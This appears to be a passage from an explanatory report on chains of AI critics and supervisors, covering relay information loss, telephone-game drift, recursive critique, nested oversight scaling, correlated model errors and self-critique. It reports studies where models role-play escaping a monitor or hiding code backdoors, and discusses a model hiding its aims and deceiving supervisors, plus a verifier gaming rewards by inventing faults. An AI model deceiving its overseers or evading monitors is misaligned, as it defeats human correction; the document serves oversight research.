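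Knowing only which molecule was better barely helped, and misplaced critiques were worse than no feedback. The full text raised the average slightly above that of the best molecules in a database of 260,000, but it included chemical properties and comparisons with known drugs that the other versions lacked. The experiment therefore shows that giving the model this information in words helps, but not how much of the gain came from the critique's direction and how much from new facts.

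Song and colleagues found limits to Feedback Descent, which changes only a text, as a substitute for training. With their 8-billion-parameter actor, it scored 8.25 on stories, well above GRPO's 6.83, but on Knights and Knaves it left the actor at 5.5%, about where it had started. Self-distillation, which used critiques to change the actor's parameters, reached 80.2% on Knights and Knaves.

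## Does the loss grow with every model added to the chain?

In Ye and Benton's experiments, the expert's judgement reached the actor through a proxy, so information could be lost at two points. In longer chains, a second model may summarise a critic's report for a third, or one model may supervise another that is itself a supervisor. In the simplest mathematical case, every added model increases the loss. Real chains can do better or worse than that, depending largely on whether the later models can check the original work.

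### A second relay in the notebook example

The critic that names the wrong step correctly 80% of the time, and otherwise picks another at random, conveys 1.72 of the 3 bits. Suppose a second model sees only the critic's message and passes it on. It repeats the named step 80% of the time and otherwise names one of the other seven at random. The final message is right if both models are right, or if the second model's slip happens to undo the critic's mistake:

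```
P(right)            =  0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.2/7)  =  0.6457
P(each other step)  =  (1 − 0.6457) / 7           =  0.0506
H(W | M₂)           =  −0.6457 · log₂ 0.6457 − 7 · 0.0506 · log₂ 0.0506
                    ≈  1.93 bits
I(W; M₂)            =  3 − 1.93  ≈  1.07 bits
```

Further relays of the same kind continue the decline:

| Models in the chain | Final message names the wrong step | Bits left |
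|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.72 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.67 |
| 4 | 43% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 36% | 0.27 |

A reader who guessed would be right one time in eight (12.5%). Each relay multiplies the chain's advantage over guessing by about 0.77. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves the same rule for yes-or-no votes. A vote that starts with an advantage μ₀ over a coin toss and passes through L relays, each with reliability γ, keeps an advantage of γᴸ·μ₀. Like the data processing inequality, the proof assumes that no new evidence enters the chain.

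It also assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the second model still garbles 20% of messages. If the critic was already wrong in all of those messages, the final message correctly identifies the faulty step 83% of the time, because garbling a wrong answer occasionally produces the right one by chance. If the critic was right in all of them, the figure is 60%.

An early test of step-by-step work found that errors accumulated faster than they would if they were independent. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 simplify nested arithmetic expressions one operation at a time. It got 66% right with one level of nesting. If each further level had failed independently at the same rate, it would have got 44% right with two levels and 29% with three, but it got 39% and 17%, apparently because longer expressions also made each step harder. Working in steps was still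 far better than answering directly, which got 1.6% right with three levels.

### Telephone games

Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how stories change as people retell them, using a version of the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method for language models. A model reworked a text written by a person, a fresh copy of the model reworked the result, and so on for 50 steps. The experiment used 20 starting texts and six models that are now well out of date. Each chain had one of three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

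Software measured how rude, how positive, how difficult and how long the text was at each step. To find out whether different texts drifted towards the same point, the researchers fitted a straight line to the first and last values:

```
final value  =  I + s × initial value
attractor    =  I / (1 − s)
strength     =  1 − s
```

If difficulty is measured in years of schooling, and I is 6 and s is 0.6, the attractor is 15. A text that starts at 10 ends at 12, and one that starts at 20 ends at 18. Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense, but that means little by itself because any slope between −1 and 1 produces one, so the attractor's strength is more informative.

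Rudeness converged most strongly, quickly falling almost to zero. Rephrasing largely preserved how positive the texts were, while looser instructions changed it more. GPT-3.5 shortened texts, while GPT-4o-mini lengthened them. A single reworking preserved a text's difficulty, but repeated reworking changed it dramatically. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's versions were less rude than Llama3-8B's after one step, but Llama3-8B's were much less rude after nine.

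Testing one message doesn't let a developer predict how a chain of models will behave. Passing on another model's critique is most like rephrasing, the task in which Perez and colleagues found the weakest drift. But they measured style, so their results don't show whether a critique that names step 5 would still name it after 50 retellings.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested whether facts stayed accurate through repeated translation. Small models translated English passages of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each result into single statements and checked them against the original. One chain, which went through Thai, began with a report that a court had fined a lorry driver after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. In the version after ten rounds, a bus was fined $50,000.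 In the version after 50, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion.

Several conditions affected the rate of loss:

- **Language.** On news articles, the factual score fell 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French when Llama 3.1 8B translated, and 5.4 times as fast with Mistral 7B. The models had probably seen much less Thai in training.
- **Length of the chain.** With two intermediate languages and a random mix of the two models, only 6.3% of statements still agreed with the original after ten rounds. With four intermediate languages, 5.4% did. By round 100, both figures were about 4%.
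- **Number of models.** Adding Gemma 2 9B to the mix slowed the loss in translation, leaving 7.5% after ten rounds, but it sped up the loss when the task was rephrasing in English. What a model adds seems to matter more than how many there are.
- **Temperature.** With almost no randomness in the output, accuracy dipped for two rounds and then held steady. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling.
- **Prompt.** An instruction not to add, omit or change any detail preserved more than a bare request to translate.

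Mohamed and colleagues call some distortion unavoidable, but they tested only models with seven to nine billion parameters. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) tested stronger and weaker models instructed to re-encode information faithfully. The strong models showed no telephone effect. With a weak model, the loss depended heavily on the message's format. The strong and weak conditions differed in several ways, so capability may not fully explain the results.

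The researchers also planted a false name in the weak model's chains. When the name was present at the third relay, it was still there at the sixth in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. A fixed format helped the model copy accurately, but accurate copying also preserves errors. If a critic's output mistakenly marks step 2 of the notebook bill as wrong, a perfect relay will pass that mistake on.

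*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that use language models to simulate human societies, tested how much of the effect comes from the instructions by repeating an earlier telephone game with 15 agents. The original instructions were to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". The auditors ran the game with that line, without it, and with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. They measured how similar in meaning each message was to the first.

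Without the request for accuracy, the messages drifted significantly faster. The auditors found no significant difference between giving no instruction and asking for inaccuracy, though a real difference is possible (p = 0.079). They conclude that the earlier study had measured instruction-following rather than a natural tendency of artificial societies. This is a problem for simulating human gossip, but it means a developer can slow the drift by asking for accuracy.

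These experiments leave out most of what a supervisor does. *Lost Before Translation* (2026), which uses the same kind of chain, explains that giving every model the same instruction isolates the effect of repetition. In a chain of supervisors, each level has its own task, and a later model can often see the original work.

### Later readers who can check the source

A second model that reads the notebook solution directly can recover information that the critic lost. Suppose it is also right 80% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. Someone who reads both reports gets 2.37 bits. The two reports agree 65% of the time, and when they do, they are right in 99% of cases. If the second model only relayed the first report, the reader would get 1.07 bits. If both models always made the same mistakes, the reader would get 1.72 bits, the same as from one report.

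Access to the source helps only if the later model uses it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a weaker judge had to decide whether a stronger model's solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle was correct. The judge could see the problem and the solution both with and without a critic. Adding a critic still improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. In those pairings, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, and almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement.

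The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions there, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had a critique to read. The judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it. Adding a supervisor can therefore reduce checking. With only five pairings, the experiment can't separate this effect from differences in the models' general ability.

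People behaved somewhat similarly in an experiment that predates current models. Ought, a research organisation, wanted to know whether people who each see only a small part of a hard problem can solve it together. According to Ought's *Factored Cognition*, developers can record how people think in short, explicit steps and train models to imitate those steps. If many such steps add up to difficult reasoning, a system built from them could do more than one person can. Paul Christiano's proposal for supervising advanced AI, iterated distillation and amplification, depends on this idea.

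In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment, run from September to November 2018, in which 103 programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

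The players started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, one line of code wrongly ruled out a digit, and the bug remained until the last of 41 players. They could all see the code, but it was hard to understand the problem and find the bug in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players also began to label and strike out notes so that later players would know what to skip.

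The players worked for 48 hours in total, or an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed, so four out of 40 is not as bad as it sounds. Many chains stopped early, and only 25 had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans say that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players, but they didn't run a proper comparison. The 41-player chain is better evidence than the overall score, because it shows that an error can go uncorrected by dozens of readers when none of them has time to check.

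### Supervisors of supervisors

A second supervisor can also review the first one's critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether judging a critique is easier than writing one, and judging a critique of a critique easier still. They recruited 32 graduates. Some answered multiple-choice questions. Others compared two of those answers, wrote a critique and chose their own answer, and others did the same with two critiques. People at every level could see the question and all the earlier work.

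On high-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for the first answers to 82.5% after critiques and 90.6% after critiques of critiques. But each critique of critiques draws on about five people's work, and the best majority vote using the same amount of work reached 86.6%, so critiquing the critiques added 4 points. On the other four tasks, it added at most 1.6 points, or one question out of 64. A third level of criticism, tested on two tasks, beat the best majority vote using the same amount of work by 2.6 and 3.9 points.

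The gains stopped sooner when people judged a model's work. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone got 43.8% right. They got 68.8% after comparing answers from Qwen2.5-72B, 70.3% after comparing the model's critiques of those answers, and 65.6% after comparing its critiques of those critiques. The model's own accuracy barely changed from level to level (63.3%, 61.7% and 64.1%), so its higher-level critiques gave people little new information. Current models may do better, but these results give no reason to expect that adding levels will help by itself.

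In those tests, every level examined the same question. Nested oversight is more ambitious. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model that checks the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often such a sequence would succeed. They treat each check as a game between a Guard, the supervisor, and a Houdini, a model that tries to get past it. Both have Elo ratings, as chess players do:

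```
P(Guard wins)  =  1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))
```

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

Each model also has a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. Engels and colleagues assume that as this rating increases, skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and then levels off. They estimated the slopes by having models play four games: the party game Mafia, debates before a judge, hiding and finding backdoors in code, and a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a company while a monitor tries to stop it.

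Dividing a large capability gap into several steps makes each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If general ability helps both sides equally, the probability that all n checks succeed is

```
P  =  [1 + 10^((d/n − a) / 400)]^(−n)
```

where d is the total gap in general rating and a is the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. For a gap of 400 points, the formula gives:

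| Steps | No advantage | Advantage of 400 | Advantage of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |

Some extra steps help if supervising is easier than evading supervision, though the size of that advantage matters much more than the number of steps. Otherwise, extra steps only add chances to fail. The best number of steps rises with the gap, d, measured in points. When the Guard's advantage is very large, the best number approaches d × ln 10 / 400, which is 2.3 for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

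In the experiments, general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis in Mafia, debate and the role-play, so the best number of steps grew with the gap. It helped Houdinis more in the backdoor game, where two steps were best over a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger gaps. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a gap of 400 points were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the role-play.

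Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. All four figures are also extrapolations, because the ratings of the models that played spanned only 274 points. The experiments tested single checks, and the formula multiplies the results as if the checks were independent. The models attempted deception only because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues present the work as a first step. The percentages are too uncertain to use as estimates of real risk, but they don't affect the condition for adding levels, which is that supervising must be easier than evading at equal ability.

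### Faults that every model shares

The assumption that checks are independent is hardest to defend when the models are copies of one another or closely related. A long-standing objection to training models on other models' feedback is that a fault they share will pass every check, and that training will then strengthen it. Whether training strengthens the fault depends on whether the critic only misses it or rates outputs higher for containing it.

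Imagine that 10% of a model's answers contain a fault that its critic can't see, and another 10% contain a different fault that the critic catches nine times in ten. The developer discards the answers that the critic rejects, trains a new model on the rest, and repeats the process. Now imagine instead that the critic picks the better of two answers and always prefers one with the hidden fault, perhaps because it sounds more confident. If each new model reproduces the proportions in its training data, the share of answers with the hidden fault changes as follows:

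| Rounds of training | Critic overlooks the fault | Critic prefers the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 19% |
| 2 | 11% | 34% |
| 3 | 11% | 57% |

When a supervisor overlooks a fault, the fault persists and grows only slightly as other faults disappear, but a fault the supervisor prefers spreads quickly. Adding more supervisors with the same preference would not stop it. Training has produced feedback loops of this second kind, which led to ever-shorter answers in Luo and colleagues' experiments and stock phrases in Constitutional AI.

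One reply is that model feedback has so far done more good than harm, as it did overall in Constitutional AI. This answers the claim that feedback from models must make them worse, but a model can improve on average and still have a fault that nobody has measured.

Another reply is that the chain needs only one reliable check from outside. In the imaginary case above, suppose a person or a program also examines the chosen answers and removes 53% of the faulty ones. The share of faulty answers then stays at 10% after the first round, despite the critic's preference. The check can be imperfect, but it must recognise a fault that the models favour. People can do this with help from a critic, as in Saunders and colleagues' experiment, but they are slower than models and sometimes less accurate.

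Using different models also helps only if their mistakes differ. The many agents that endorsed the nonexistent OpenSSL flaw all made the same one.

None of these replies fully covers a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model might do well on everything people measure but, when acting as a critic, favour answers that suit those aims. Nested oversight requires each model to pass a check before it supervises the next one, but a model that deceives its supervisor passes the check and goes on to supervise the next model.

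## Does a separate critic do better than a model criticising itself?

The main argument for a separate critic is that a model tends to repeat its own mistakes when it reviews its work. If an actor taxed the full price of the notebooks because it misread the question, a copy of that actor may misread it too and approve step 5, while a model with different training might catch the error. The main argument for self-criticism is that no message has to pass between models. An actor that reviews its own work still has its reasoning in its context, including any doubts it left out of the answer. A separate critic usually sees only the answer, and the actor then sees only the critique, which it may fail to act on, as in the Feedback Friction experiments.

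According to *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models often made their answers worse when they tried to correct them without being told whether they were right. Many earlier gains from self-correction had come from using the answer key to decide when to stop.

### The same error in a model's own text and in someone else's

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places the same error either in a model's own output or in text from another source, such as a user. Most models corrected the error much more often when it came from another source. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average rate of 64.5% for this "blind spot" across 14 open models. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, two commercial Anthropic models that are now old, had rates of 52.5% and 41.4%.

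Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average rate by 89.3%, to about 7%. The word contains no information about the error, so the models must already have been able to find it but weren't checking for it. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit of a separate critic by prompting the actor to check its answer, or by showing the answer to a fresh copy of the same model as if someone else had written it.

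### Self-criticism at equal cost

Critiques and revisions use tokens that the actor could spend on solving the problem several more times. Software can then take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. A fair test gives both approaches the same number of tokens, and Mirzaei ran one in July 2026 with seven methods:

- **Chain of thought:** the model writes one step-by-step solution.
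- **Plan-and-Solve:** it writes a plan before the solution.
- **Self-Refine:** it criticises and rewrites its solution three times.
- **Reflexion:** it judges its own answer and tries again, up to three times, if it thinks the answer is wrong.
- **Forced Reflexion:** Mirzaei's variant, which always makes the three extra attempts.
- **Best-of-N:** it writes eight solutions and picks the one it considers best.
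- **Multi-agent debate:** three copies read and revise one another's solutions for two rounds, then vote.

The actors were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each answered 150 school problems from GSM8K and 150 competition problems from MATH-500, and no method had access to the right answers. As a baseline, Mirzaei sampled 16 solutions to each question and calculated how the accuracy of a majority vote rises with the number of tokens. On GSM8K, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% right with Self-Refine, using an average of 1,374 tokens. One sampled solution took 285 tokens, so the same number of tokens is enough for almost five solutions, and a majority vote using that many tokens got 92.3%.

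No method was reliably better than voting with the same budget in any of the six combinations of model and test. Methods did reliably worse than voting in ten of the 36 comparisons, though only two of these results remain reliable under a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons at once. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-N, in which the model inspects its own output, scored lower than voting in all 18 of their comparisons. The table shows the differences from voting in percentage points. The last column uses only the eight solutions from Best-of-N and compares the model's choice with the most common answer among them.

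| Model and test | Self-Refine | Forced Reflexion | Best-of-N | Choosing instead of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −6.3 | −5.0 | −7.7 | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −9.0 | −8.1 | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | −4.7 | −5.3 | −4.9 | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | −5.1 | −4.2 | −14.1 | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | −3.6 | −5.5 | −2.6 | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | −6.3 | −10.1 | −2.4 | −1.3 |

The penalty for choosing among solutions is no longer distinguishable from zero at 7 billion parameters (last column). The larger model mostly agreed with the vote, choosing a different answer on only 8 of the 150 GSM8K questions and 24 of the MATH-500 questions. When they differed and one of them was right, the model was right only 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500, so it still wasn't a better judge than the vote. The smallest model picked the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the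 time.

Self-Refine was exactly as accurate as a single chain of thought in five of the six settings, so its critiques and revisions had no net effect. Voting did better because its accuracy rose with the extra tokens. Forced Reflexion did slightly worse than a single chain of thought in most settings. The original Reflexion had no effect with the smallest model, which marked all its answers correct and so never retried.

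These results cover only small models and mathematics problems with one checkable answer. They also depend partly on a limit of 1,024 tokens per output, which cut off some long solutions. This hurts methods that return a single solution more than voting, which can still produce an answer when a few solutions are lost. When Mirzaei counted only the MATH-500 questions that every method had answered readably, which were probably the easier ones, the 7-billion-parameter model's Best-of-N result rose from 2.4 points below the baseline to 2.7 above it, and its Self-Refine result rose from 6.3 below to 4.5 below. Stories and research reports have no most common answer to count, so self-criticism has a weaker competitor on those tasks.

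In the experiment, self-criticism was a poor use of tokens for these actors. The experiment didn't include a critic from another model, which might have been a poor use of tokens too.

### Judging one's own errors and other models' errors

RealCritic, the benchmark that scores a critique by the correction written with it, tested both separate critics and self-criticism. When six models criticised and corrected their own solutions, average accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.1 points for five of them and rose by 3.3 for OpenAI's o1-mini. But o1-mini's initial scores were oddly low on some tests. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it got 68.1%, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model got 88.6%. Part of o1-mini's gain may therefore have come from something simpler than better reasoning, such as stating the answer in the expected form.

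All six models did better with other models' solutions. Half of those solutions were right to begin with, and 55% to 66% were right after criticism and correction. The improvement may not come from having a separate critic, because Tang and colleagues used different solutions in the two tests, and the ones from other models contained more errors to repair. Four of the six models would also have got more questions right by solving them from scratch than by correcting another model's attempt, although for Llama the difference was only 0.2 points.

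Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, made a broader comparison with 37 models and nine tests. Their verifier reasons about a solution and then accepts or rejects it, without sending the solver a critique. The solver keeps writing new solutions until the verifier accepts one. If this continues for long enough, the improvement is

```
gain  =  share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right
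```

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a verifier accepts 90% of its right solutions. If the verifier also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, out of 100 solutions it accepts 54 right and 12 wrong. About 82% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 points. If it instead accepts 60% of the wrong ones, it accepts 24 wrong solutions, and the gain falls to 9 points.

Gains from verification were smallest when a model verified its own solutions, larger when it verified those of another model in its family, and largest when it verified those of a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. Among pairs from different families, the verifier accepted more wrong solutions and the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more alike.

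Training models to reason reduced the gain from self-verification and increased the gain from verifying solutions from other model families. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already do much of the checking while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model finds less. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

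Some of the difference may come from how hard the questions are rather than from shared errors. A strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where any verifier would struggle to spot them. When the strong model verifies a weaker one from another family, many of the mistakes are on questions it can easily answer itself. Gains were also smaller on factual questions, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the solver, than on Sudoku, logic and mathematics, where checking is often easier than solving.

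A test of individual reasoning steps gave a similar but less consistent result. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, collected 3,872 pieces of reasoning by six models about sound recordings and marked which steps were wrong. As critics, four of the six models were worse at finding errors in their own reasoning than in the other models', and two were better. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, the two best open critics overall. Here too, the strongest models' errors may simply have been harder to find.

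### How much a different model family helps

A critic from another developer should share fewer of a model's errors than a copy of that model would, but two studies from 2025 suggest that this advantage shrinks as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. This was more common when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and also when both were more accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

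Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much these similarities matter. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

```
P(both accept a false claim)  =  p₁·p₂ + ρ·√[ p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ]
```

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the examples below, I take ρ from their measurements but invent the error rates.

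| Error rates of the two models | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.36 (same family) | 9.8% |
| 20% and 20% | 0.26 (different families) | 8.2% |
| 20% and 15% | 0.36 (same family) | 8.1% |

In this example, choosing a second model from another family helps about as much as choosing a same-family model with an error rate of 15% instead of 20%.

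The measurements use probes trained to read a model's judgement of a claim from its hidden states, applied to 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so developers would do better to test specific pairs than to assume that models from different families will work well together. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Kohli that a panel of nine frontier judges provides only about as much independent information as two votes.

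This seems to conflict with the larger gains that Lu and colleagues found across families, but the tasks differ. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge fixed claims that neither had written. A critic normally judges the actor's own text, where the actor's blind spots may already have caused errors. Gorbett and colleagues expect that the models' errors could be more correlated in that case.

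They also propose detecting some shared errors without an answer key by asking both models about a claim and its opposite. For the notebook bill, the two claims might be "the tax applies to £360" and "the tax applies to £324". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. If both accept £360 and reject £324, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in writing were false, and this check could show without an answer key that at least 11% were false.

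### Weak critics and strong actors

A critic can also be useful because it takes less compute to run than the actor. Jin and colleagues had a weak model criticise a stronger one. Each attempt with the critic required two answers from the strong model, one before the critique and one after, so eight attempts with a critic should be compared with 16 without one. The experiments seemed to show large gains, but they compared equal numbers of attempts.

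The measure, pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is right. The table compares pass@16 for the actor alone with pass@8 for the versions with a critic. The last column gives the results with deliberately bad critiques.

| Test | Actor alone, 16 attempts | Weak critic, 8 attempts | Bad critiques, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 83.84 | 86.36 | 80.81 |
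| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.82 | 88.05 | 85.24 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 86.67 | 85.00 | – |

The critic's advantage on GPQA shrinks to 2.5 points, or about five questions, and on AIME the actor alone solves one more problem out of 60. The gain is still large only on IFEval. Most of that gain also appeared when the critiques were bad, so it may come largely from the second try. The comparison still slightly favours the critic because it doesn't count the weak model's tokens or the longer text the actor has to read.

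Pass@k also overstates the benefit of any method that makes answers more varied, because one lucky correct answer counts as success. A user without an answer key wouldn't know which attempt to trust. With a single attempt on GPQA, the critic raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model on the weak model's critiques, using token-by-token distillation like that in the variational method described earlier. After each round of training, the weak model criticised the strong model's new answers.

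The gains were modest and, on science questions, unstable. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 129 questions with critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. On IFEval, a 14-billion-parameter model rose from 61.6% to a final score of 68.7%.

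Even these results needed more supervision than a weak critic can give. Software kept a critique for training only if the actor's revised answer was right, which requires an answer key. The method would need another filter for tasks that nobody can check. The experiments also didn't test the strong model criticising itself, so they can't show whether the weak critic contributed anything that the strong model lacked.

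### A strong critic and a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had a strong actor and a strong critic address a weaker judge. The critic was the same model as the actor, but it was free to agree or disagree with the actor's answer. Depending on the pairing, the model solved 60 to 74% of the tasks as an actor and classified 76 to 91% of answers correctly as a critic. A critic that approved everything would have been right only about as often as the actor, so these models caught many errors made by copies of themselves.

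The experiment found gains of 7 to 16 points in three of its five pairings, measured against a judge that had also read the actor's argument for its answer. A simpler baseline is a judge that sees only the task and the answer. Debate helped only in the pairings where the critic classified answers better than this baseline judge. After reading the critique, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic, so it improved by roughly the critic's lead over the baseline. In the two pairings without a gain, that lead was 0.7 points in one and slightly negative in the other.

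A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdict without the judge, with about the same accuracy. The judge is needed when the critic might be dishonest, but nobody instructed the critics in this experiment to mislead it. The benefit did seem to depend on having a critic and not just another speaker. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that argued for its own answer didn't close the gap.

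### Training one model to do both jobs

The self-critics in Mirzaei's test had no special training in criticism. Mirzaei notes that, at about 7 billion parameters, a trained verifier has beaten majority voting while an untrained one only matched it, and concludes that training is probably what makes a verifier worth the tokens it uses. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training in verification can also help models solve problems. On six mathematics tests, models trained only to verify their own solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and sometimes more, with shorter reasoning.

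In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the most developed system of this kind, which writes and checks mathematical proofs. They began with a problem much like the one Mirzaei found. When DeepSeek's model wrote a proof and then assessed it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained the two roles separately before combining them:

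1. Mathematicians score proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). A verifier learns to list a proof's faults and predict its score, and earns 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.
2. A verifier could earn the full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore also rate the verifier's analyses, and a meta-verifier learns to predict those ratings. The verifier's reward is then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of its analysis. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.
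3. The actor starts as a copy of the verifier. It learns to write a proof followed by an analysis and score of its own work.

If the output has the right format, the actor's reward is

```
0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m
```

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the actor's own score and m is the rating of its self-analysis. If m is 1, the rewards are:

| Proof | Actor calls it complete | Actor scores it correctly |
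|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Minor errors | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The actor always gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, but a higher reward still for writing a better proof. It can therefore get the highest reward by finding and fixing its own errors before it finishes.

As the actor improved, its proofs became harder to check, so Shao and colleagues sampled many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported fault. A proof received a low score if enough analyses reported faults that the meta-verifier confirmed, and full marks if none did. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, and they agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks. The next verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs.

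The finished system uses one model both to write proofs and to criticise them. For the hardest problems it wrote 64 proofs, produced 64 analyses of each, and revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results and found it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof.

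These results show that a model can learn to criticise its own work well, given a verifier that mathematicians helped to train. But it's unclear whether it does this as well as a separate critic would, because Shao and colleagues didn't run the final search with a different model as verifier and the same amount of compute. The actor, verifier and meta-verifier also all came from the same family, so they may share faults that only the human graders could catch.

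Combined systems are harder to assess without human graders. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score an answer against a rubric, explain the score, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. The model improved 73% of answers and made about 7% worse. But GPT-5 wrote the model's training examples and also graded its rewrites, so some of the improvement may reflect GPT-5's own preferences.

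## When does a planner with workers beat one model that sees everything?

A planner has to write its instructions before the work exists, whereas a critic reads finished work. Each worker sees only the planner's instructions and whatever the other workers send it, so it may lack a fact that the planner had read. A single model has every fact in its context, along with everything else it has read and written, so it may overlook what matters. Which problem is worse depends on the task, the model and how much computation each design may use.

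### One model against five divided designs

Tran and Kiela gave both kinds of design the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Their questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two datasets in which the answer depends on a chain of facts. They compared a single model with five designs:

- **Sequential:** a planner splits the question into ordered steps. Each worker does one step after reading the earlier results, and a final model writes the answer.
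- **Parallel subtasks:** workers solve separate parts of the question at the same time.
- **Roles:** two workers try to answer the whole question, a third collects facts and a fourth looks for pitfalls.
- **Debate:** two workers answer, then criticise each other's answers.
- **Ensemble:** several workers answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

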